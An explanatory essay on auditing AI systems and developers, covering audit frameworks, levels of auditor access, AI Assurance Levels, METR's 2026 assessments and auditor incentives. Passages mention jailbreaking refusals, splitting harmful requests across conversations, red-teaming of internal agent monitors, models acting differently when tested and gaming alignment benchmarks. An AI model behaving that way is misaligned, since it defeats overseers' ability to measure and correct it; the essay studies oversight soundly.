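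Such attacks can be hard to assess from developers' reports because the reports count different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results published by AI developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, allowing thirty attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini allowed between five and thirty attempts depending on the task. None of these counts can simply replace n in the formula. A 0% reported without the number of tests is even less informative, since it may have been rounded.

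For deliberate attacks, auditors would do better to report who tried to break the system, how long they had, what access they had and what they found. A buyer can then see how much effort the system withstood, though not its failure rate.

### Grading, correcting and reporting

The auditors next compare the evidence with the pass rules and reach a finding on each criterion. The Commission allows conclusions to be positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion on a legal obligation makes the overall opinion on those obligations negative. Auditors must have "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, and must explain any case where they could not reach it. Auditors who don't want to fail a client could choose "positive with comments" instead, so the Commission restricts it to companies that have complied. The comments may cover the company's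 benchmarks or suggest improvements that would not substantively change the conclusion.

Lam and colleagues would then let the company read the report before publication, but only to correct factual errors and omissions that may have materially affected it. Sortwell could point out that some of the records came from version 3 of its software, but it could not ask the auditors to describe a ratio of 0.70 as "broadly comparable". This step fails when the company uses it to negotiate the verdict. A written record of each requested change would make that easier to detect.

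Lam and colleagues want the published report to contain at least the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. It can also describe the scope, the work done and the auditor's independence. They note that most AI auditors do not publish their results or procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. An unpublished report may help Sortwell fix its product, but it gives the hospital group no assurance because the group cannot read it.

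The last step is to check the company's fixes against the auditors' recommendations, using new evidence from the company. The ICO made 296 recommendations in its recruitment audits. The companies accepted 97% of them in full and 3% in part, but these figures don't show how many were carried out. The ICO followed up only with certain companies where significant risks or breaches remained, and confirmed that those companies had worked towards the fixes.

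Sortwell's auditors should repeat all the comparisons on the repaired version, including the one for age, because a change that helps older applicants may affect the ratios for women or ethnic minorities.

### A framework tested on two systems

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to turn most of these steps into a kit that trained assessors could use on any AI system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "assurance" to mean a process that examines both how a team built a system and what the system does, preferably at several points during development. They define a third party as someone outside the team that builds and runs the system. This definition is looser than the ISO/IEC one, although their report template requires assessors to be independent of the whole organisation.

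One of the kit's four components is the responsibility matrix, a grid with six groups (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities) on one axis and the stages of a system's life, from the first idea to monitoring, on the other. Assessors use it to decide whom to question about what. Kim and colleagues leave its cells blank because responsibilities differ between projects.

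The interview protocol has questions for each group. Leaders, for example, say whether they formally assessed the system's value and what would cause them to shut it down. Developers describe how they chose their performance measures, and users describe how the system's output affects their decisions. Assessors also collect data, code, models and documents.

The auditors record their judgements in the maturity matrix, which covers 41 topics. Each topic gets one rating for process and another for outcome, from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"). One topic, for example, is whether a system suits the organisation. The team gets a 1 for process if it never considered how people do the task today, and the system gets a 1 for outcome if the existing way of working is better in every relevant respect.

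The report template turns these 82 ratings into a grade for each stage and one for the whole system:

| Grade | Meaning | Rule for a stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inadequate access | Assessors could not rate a topic |
| 2 | Below basic industry expectations | At least one rating of 1 |
| 3 | Meets basic expectations but not best practice | Lowest rating is 2 |
| 4 | Meets best practice | Every rating is 3 or 4 |

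The overall grade is that of the weakest stage, so a strong score elsewhere cannot hide a serious fault, and a company that withholds evidence cannot get a good grade. But a system with one lagging topic gets the same overall grade as a system with forty lagging topics, so a buyer needs to see the separate ratings. Those ratings also depend heavily on judgement. For example, the levels for consulting the people concerned differ mainly in whether the team used "some", "most" or "all" of their input, and two assessors could disagree about where "some" becomes "most".

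Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. They interviewed four employees about a tool for tagging business documents, which a large company had already abandoned, and seven people about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still being tested. One participant said the document team had been "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted evidence of its effects on people but had no way to get it. The interviews also showed that staff turnover had left gaps in what people knew about earlier decisions.

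Six experts then heard a short presentation of the framework. Most thought it comprehensive and expected experienced assessors to learn it easily. One found it too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A third expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment.

These results show that the questions can uncover problems, which is a useful but modest finding. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documents in either trial, so they did not test the half of the matrix that concerns outcomes. They did not interview anyone from the affected communities or compare the framework with another method. They also used the first system to design the matrix, then applied the matrix to that same system. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

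The framework of Lam and colleagues is narrower. They start from a particular law or standard and derive a set of conditions, all of which a system must meet. For New York City's law on hiring software, they wrote 14 criteria covering the bias analysis, the person or committee responsible for bias risks, and the company's risk assessment. They want a published verdict on each criterion, followed by a certificate showing the overall result. BABL AI has used the method in paid audits since 2022, so it has been used more in practice than the Carnegie Mellon framework, though Lam and colleagues do not measure whether the audited systems improved.

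A team still designing its software would probably learn more from Kim and colleagues, who look for bad ideas before anyone has built them and recommend the next improvement. A buyer like the hospital group would usually get more from Lam and colleagues, because it could see which requirements the system had met. But their method depends on the quality of those requirements, and they warn that an overly restrictive law can reduce an audit to a checklist.

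### Is an audit only a longer checklist?

A structured audit can resemble a checklist, since one framework has 41 topics and the other has 14 criteria. But a self-assessment usually ends with the company's answer, while a good audit tests that answer, preferably against records that nobody created for the auditors. The ICO discovered through such testing that a stated period of one year was in practice indefinite.

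Auditors can also follow up a suspicion. If they find an odd result in one customer's records, they may ask for another customer's records or interview someone the company had not suggested. At the end, an identifiable person or firm, independent of the company, signs a conclusion and is accountable for it. Under ISAE 3000, the signatory must be competent, follow ethical rules and remain sceptical throughout.

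Many audits lack one or more of these features. Akula and Garibay (2021) observe in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* that an auditor who can see only the development process, not the algorithm, has to rely on checklists, an approach they consider suitable for low-risk uses. The two trials by Kim and colleagues also lacked outside evidence, although interviews with users revealed complaints that a product manager filling in a form might have left out.

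An audit can also resemble a checklist when its criteria concern only paperwork. Brown reports that most requirements in the first audits under the EU's platform rules were procedural, such as whether a company had a risk process and followed its own policies. Large accounting firms could handle those. Criteria for how the algorithms behaved were largely missing, and each audit firm had to develop its own.

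The hospital group can check the methods section of Sortwell's audit report for these weaknesses. If the auditors selected the records themselves, explained the sample size and signed a conclusion on each criterion, the group has evidence that a checklist could not provide. If they only read policies and interviewed managers, the report is little better evidence than a carefully completed checklist.

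## Auditors' access to AI developers and levels of assurance

An audit report should also state what the company let the auditors see. Suppose Sortwell rebuilds its ranking software on a general-purpose model from Larkfield, an invented frontier developer. Sortwell can show an auditor its own records but not Larkfield's. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company in Sortwell's position is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model its software is built on.

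Larkfield claims that its model will not help people break into computer systems. How far an auditor can confirm this depends on the kind of access Larkfield allows.

### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor can use public documents, such as the "system card" that a developer publishes with a new model, to learn what Larkfield claims and which tests it reports, and can check those claims against Larkfield's published policies. But public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and the auditor cannot tell whether Larkfield left out a bad result. Most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and publicly available products.

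With black-box access, the auditor can query the model and see its answers, which provide evidence about the system itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. The auditor can try new inputs, repeat them easily, and use the same method whatever the model's internal design. If the model writes working attack code, the auditor has disproved Larkfield's claim and needs no further access. A long run of refusals is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or may have it but have learned to refuse. In the second case, somebody may find a wording that gets around the refusal.

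That ambiguity is one reason for auditors to have more than query access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors with white-box access (to a model's weights and internal calculations) can mount stronger attacks and study how the model produces its answers. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further). If a little extra training gets Larkfield to write working attack code it had refused to write, the model probably had most of the skill already. A thief who stole the weights could do the same training. For similar reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test versions without safeguards, to estimate the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed.

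Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code and the results of internal tests. The auditor might discover from these records that Larkfield trained the model on the test questions, so that a good score means little, or that it ran ten tests and published the best three. Records of computing use might reveal a large training run that appears in no other document.

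Interviews and governance records provide evidence about decisions. If Larkfield's policy requires the safety team to approve each release, the auditor can compare the date of approval with the date of launch, then ask the team whether anyone pressured them to approve it. This can show that Larkfield broke its own rule, but not how the model behaves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers interviews essential. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), he told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is the same as giving none, because the auditor can't get anything done.

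The two papers on access disagree less than their titles suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats querying as necessary, leaves open when an auditor needs more, and notes that querying avoids some of the risks of deeper access. For a frontier model, I would side with Casper and colleagues, because the most worrying claims are about what someone could make the model do if they tried hard.

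### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can both report "no serious problems" after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible. A level describes how much confidence the audit supports, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

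| Level | Scope and length | Access | What auditors take on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system; weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Most of the company's own statements | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably assists novel cyberattacks |
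| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices; months | Some model internals; samples of training logs; computing records; decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule |
| AAL-3, high | The whole company; several years | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
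| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, including its hardware; continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | That nobody has a wholly new method of evasion or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

The most important difference between the levels is whether auditors can catch deception as well as mistakes. At AAL-1, auditors can find a dangerous ability that standard tests reveal, or a glaring conflict between a policy and the documents. At AAL-2, they can also catch carelessness and selective reporting in the areas they sample. If Larkfield secretly kept a second, unfiltered model on separate computers, auditors at either level would probably miss it. At AAL-3, they should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is based on the standard used in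 arms control treaty verification, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI and wanted the leading developers to move up to AAL-2 soon. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 and AAL-4.

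The scheme is useful mainly because it requires auditors to state what they did not check. But each level assumes a particular combination of time, access, scope and independence, and real assessments don't always fit one. For example, an auditor could spend months inside a company and study only one question. The levels also don't supply criteria, so two AAL-2 audits of Larkfield could reach opposite verdicts.

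### Why the audit covers the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to focus mainly on the company, because a correct finding about one model can give the wrong impression of the company's overall risk. They call this an "abstraction error".

A frontier developer has many models at once. Larkfield's public chatbot might have careful safeguards while its engineers use an unreleased version with permission to edit the company's code. An auditor who tests only the chatbot learns nothing about the version that could do more damage. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help someone who splits the job into harmless-looking pieces across several. Security matters too, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the public service's safeguards. At least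 two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

Tests of internal systems suggest that this concern is justified. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Testing a model through its public interface would not have covered these monitoring systems.

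Auditing a whole company is harder than testing a model because auditors have to examine the company's models, software, computing hardware and decision-making, and there is no standard method yet for combining the results into one judgement. Until there is, a narrow audit that clearly states its limits may be more useful than a broad one with a vague conclusion.

### When a finding should lapse

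Audit findings about AI can go out of date within days. Suppose Larkfield's auditors set a limit: no more than 0.5% of a fixed set of hacking requests may produce a usable answer. They find that version 3 of the model answers 4% of the requests, and that a separate filter blocks 95% of those answers before the user sees them. The share that gets through is

4% × 5% = 0.2%,

so Larkfield passes. In July it releases version 3.1, which it has trained to refuse fewer harmless questions. The new version also answers 12% of the hacking requests, in a style that the filter recognises less well. The filter now blocks 85% of the answers:

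12% × 15% = 1.8%.

Larkfield now exceeds the limit by a wide margin, though the filter has not changed and the finding about version 3 is still true. A customer who reads the old report in August would be badly misled. Larkfield could also exceed the limit without changing the model, for instance by loosening the filter or giving the model a new tool.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. A finding would lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance if those conditions changed materially. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor changes in the model's everyday behaviour. In aviation, an organisation must similarly seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean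 it no longer meets the requirements.

It is hard to decide which changes are material. Developers adjust their systems constantly, and if every adjustment cancelled a finding, auditors would never finish. If Larkfield alone decided, it would have an obvious reason to call version 3.1 a minor update. The auditors could avoid some disputes by choosing a short set of tests in advance and rerunning the same tests on every new version.

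### How outside assessments worked in 2026

Governments test some frontier models before release. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems that developers then fixed. But much of the detailed public evidence comes from METR. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for this work, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Of the 15 model evaluations listed there, 12 were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three were of Chinese models, which METR evaluated without the developers' involvement.

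The lightest assessments are tests before release. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks through an API, a connection that lets software query the model. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR wanted to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities but did not have enough hard tasks. It still judged, based partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

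Self-assessment can be part of the evidence in these tests. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

METR also reviews the risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits, though three METR employees are among their paper's many co-authors.

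Later reviews show that an assessor can publicly disagree with the company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of AI automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised, among other things, the sample size and framing of a survey of model use that the report relied on. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

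*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a longer assessment, in which a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team reviewed staff surveys and data on computing, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. The assessment resembles an AAL-2 audit in its length and use of interviews, but it concentrated on one question, and METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

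Readers outside Anthropic cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent deletion, but readers still have to trust METR about the missing evidence.

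Some assessors now work inside a developer. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, although it can require redactions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

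Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

Embedded evaluators can watch a model being developed and question the people who build it, but they may also come to see those people as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". It is not yet clear from the early results whether embedding makes evaluators less independent. METR's critical reviews are encouraging, but it published the May review before it had desks in the building. Most of the detailed reports also concern a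 single developer that agreed to take part, so they are a poor guide to what auditors would find at a reluctant one.

### Secrets, experts and immature tests

Developers have a security reason to limit access, since every outsider with sensitive information is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill in usage credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses. To limit leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about unreleased models, which they discuss by codename.

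Brundage and colleagues suggest further precautions, such as having auditors work at the developer's offices or on monitored devices. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", whose members may see secret information but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict. Software can also let an auditor run tests on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to draw an adverse conclusion. Without that rule, Larkfield could hide its worst problem by calling it a trade secret.

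There are also too few experts. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors can't examine work that none of them understands. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for subjects such as biological weapons or computer security. Automating routine checks would leave those specialists more time for difficult judgements. Neither remedy creates many new experts quickly, and the rules on independence and payment exclude some existing ones.

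Even with better access and more staff, auditors would still be relying on immature tests. METR's difficulty with Mythos 5 was not unusual. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Tests of a model's intentions are even less mature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A developer can report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the model to do well on them. Models can also behave differently when they are being tested, so a good result does not guarantee good behaviour in use.

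Auditors can prevent some of these errors by keeping their test questions secret from the developer and by recording what will count as success before they see any results. They can also plant distinctive text in the questions to detect later whether a developer trained a model on those questions. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for research and trial audits at the higher levels of assurance.

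Cotra worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because developers make few standardised claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She proposes publishing more of the evidence so that other researchers can debate it and develop better standards. This conflicts with developers' wish to keep information from competitors. An auditor's signed conclusion may be an adequate substitute for the underlying data where the tests are well established. Tests for loss of control are not yet well established, and other researchers can learn little from a conclusion if the developer has redacted the main evidence for it.

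## Who pays, selects and oversees the auditors

An auditor who has seen the evidence still has to be willing to report it. The company under audit usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. Concern about these ties has led some researchers to define "third-party" narrowly. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of the AI assurance industry, reserves the term for reviewers who have no contract with the company they review. Under that definition, a firm that Sortwell hires is a second party, even if it is honest.

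### How a client can influence an audit

Competition on price can narrow an audit's scope. Suppose one firm quotes Sortwell $90,000 to compare applicants by sex, ethnic group, age and disability, and another quotes $40,000 to compare them only by sex and ethnic group. If Sortwell takes the cheaper offer, the report will not mention Sortwell's problem with age. Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, warns in the opinion article *Schellman CEO* that customers might mistake a favourable report of this kind for a broader endorsement of the system.

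If the auditors did look at age, Sortwell can still press for softer wording when it checks the draft for factual errors. The auditors might move the ratio of 0.70 to an appendix and write in the summary that outcomes for older applicants "offer scope for improvement", and they could defend each edit separately.

Nobody has to threaten the auditors, because they can work out for themselves what a harsh report might cost. Suppose the firm earns a profit of $20,000 a year from Sortwell and expects to keep the contract for five more years. It thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points. The expected cost of honesty is

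0.5 × 5 × $20,000 = $50,000.

Softening the finding is risky too. If the truth came out, the firm might lose $1 million of other business, but it thinks there is only a 2% chance of that:

0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000.

Softening is therefore cheaper. If the chance of discovery were 10%, its expected cost would be $100,000, and honesty would be cheaper. These figures are invented, and few auditors would calculate so coldly. Still, the comparison helps in judging reforms, which can reduce what an honest auditor stands to lose or increase what a dishonest one risks.

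Brundage and colleagues want auditors' pay to be independent of their findings, but consider this insufficient because an auditor may still believe that future work depends on a favourable report. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many small assessors as vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies whose products they evaluate.

With frontier developers, access can matter as much as money. METR takes no payment from them, but it cannot test Larkfield's next model before release unless Larkfield agrees. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part voluntarily, so assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could end the relationship. Losing it would harm some organisations less than others. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research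 wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

### When the auditor designed the controls

Sortwell might also pay a firm to design its procedure for detecting bias, then hire the same firm a year later to audit that procedure. If the procedure ignores age, the auditors have to report that their own colleagues did poor work and that the client paid for it. They may also simply miss the fault, because people who didn't think of age when writing the procedure are unlikely to think of it when checking it. Desai sees this as a threat to objectivity, as do Brundage and colleagues, who want a strict boundary between assurance and consulting.

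The best-known case comes from accounting. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it other services, which brought in more than half of the fees Enron paid the firm in 2000. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year. After Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audited. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets.

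Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* describes a more recent dispute over software that helps companies prove they follow security and privacy rules. An anonymous article accused Delve, an American start-up, of generating identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and sending certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. The accusation alone does not establish wrongdoing. Several customers announced that they were moving to rivals, but they may have done so simply to protect their own reputations. Standard templates are common in auditing, so a buyer who sees two similar reports would have to look at the evidence behind them to know whether anyone had examined the two companies.

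### The Gujarat experiment

Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about how other ways of paying auditors work in practice. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants hired and paid their own auditors, and the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the results were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit,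 while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
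| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors expected | Independent engineers measured a random 20% of readings again, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when 59% actually did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

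About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the way the regulator punished violations. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened to close them or cut off their utilities in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for plants that exceeded the limit tenfold.

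The estimated reduction of 0.21 standard deviations depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. They consider the readings genuine because these plants had long records of violations.

The plants received the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. But auditors' reported readings jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms reinforce one another. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor caught by a repeat check could still profit from a reputation for leniency. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

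### What carries over to AI

The result is relevant to AI audits because auditors' incentives look much the same whether the client makes dye or software. Gujarat already had certification, a limit on consecutive audits and the threat of expulsion when almost a third of the readings were false. This suggests that such safeguards may achieve little if the client still chooses and pays the auditor and nobody checks the work.

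Repeat checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. In Gujarat, the engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology, usually within a couple of weeks. A second firm could do something similar for Sortwell by extracting the same records and recalculating the ratio for older applicants, which should again be 0.70. If it got 0.93, one of the firms would have made a mistake that somebody could find.

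Suppose two teams test whether Larkfield's model would give serious help to someone planning a cyberattack. They choose different tasks, spend different amounts of time trying to draw out the model's abilities, and disagree about what counts as serious help. They reach different conclusions, and no instrument can settle which is right. If a fund paid the first team for agreeing with the second, the first team would learn to predict what the second would say. Two teams could also agree because they had used the same flawed test.

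It would therefore be safer to pay AI auditors for accuracy only on questions with a checkable answer, such as a count or the date of an approval. For matters of judgement, an overseer could give a second team equivalent access and ask it to repeat the audit, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. The second team would need the same version of the model, and the overseer could then publish the disagreements between the two teams.

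Random assignment needs a pool of suitable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, most of them at a handful of organisations. The draw would have to be among teams qualified for the particular job, because biologists, for example, could not usefully examine Larkfield's computer security. For some jobs there may be only two qualified teams.

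The Gujarat regulator could also shut a plant down, yet roughly three plants in ten submitted no audit in a typical year, often claiming that they were not eligible. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the dirtiest plants in the old system were especially likely to skip the audit. If AI audits remain voluntary, the developers with the most to hide can avoid them even more easily.

### The dispute over evaluators' ties

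In 2026, people also disagreed about whether the leading evaluators were independent enough. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. Critics also singled out evaluators, including individuals at METR, for ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often regard advanced AI as a grave danger.

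One complaint concerned METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

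Friendship with developers would tend to make evaluators' reports too lenient, while a conviction that AI is dangerous would tend to make them too alarming. METR's published reviews don't clearly fit either pattern. In 2026 it found one Anthropic risk report inadequate and agreed with another that catastrophic risks had been low. But a few reviews by one organisation can't show whether evaluators are biased, and outsiders can't see findings that an evaluator decided not to pursue.

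The critics have a reasonable point about the personal ties. METR's reply about timing deals with the completed investigation, but an investigator whose spouse sits on an OpenAI board should stay out of future work on OpenAI. The objection to effective altruism is stronger as a warning about shared blind spots than as a charge of bias, since any evaluator will have views about AI. People who worry about the same catastrophes may design similar tests and give less attention to, say, unfair hiring. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than the public.

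The proposed alternatives have conflicts of interest too. An executive at Booz Allen told Curi that many existing evaluations lack critical components. He may be right, but Booz Allen is a contractor that sells AI evaluations to clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A competitor would look hard for faults, but it would also have a reason to exaggerate them and to copy anything useful.

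### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

The easiest remedy is to publish auditors' ties to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and want lead auditors to hold no shares directly in a company they audit. They also favour standard contract terms, so that a company cannot pick an auditor for accepting less access or a weaker right to publish. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but the auditor still stands to lose the same $50,000.

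A limit on how much of a firm's income may come from one client addresses that loss more directly. In other fields the usual limit is 10% or 15% of annual fees. It would be awkward for firms that specialise in frontier AI because there are so few clients. A firm with six clients that paid equal fees would receive

100% ÷ 6 = 16.7%

from each, and would break both limits. It would need a seventh client to get below 15%, and an eleventh to get below 10%. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher, though firms could also take on other kinds of work.

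Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. Long ones would exclude some of the few people who understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work on narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such tie. They recognise that the lead might become a figurehead while a subcontractor does the real work. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would at least make someone answerable for them.

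### Pooled funding and assigned auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) contains the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. Developers that joined would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Larkfield could no longer choose a lenient firm or dismiss a strict one, which in the example above would remove most of what an auditor could expect to lose by reporting honestly.

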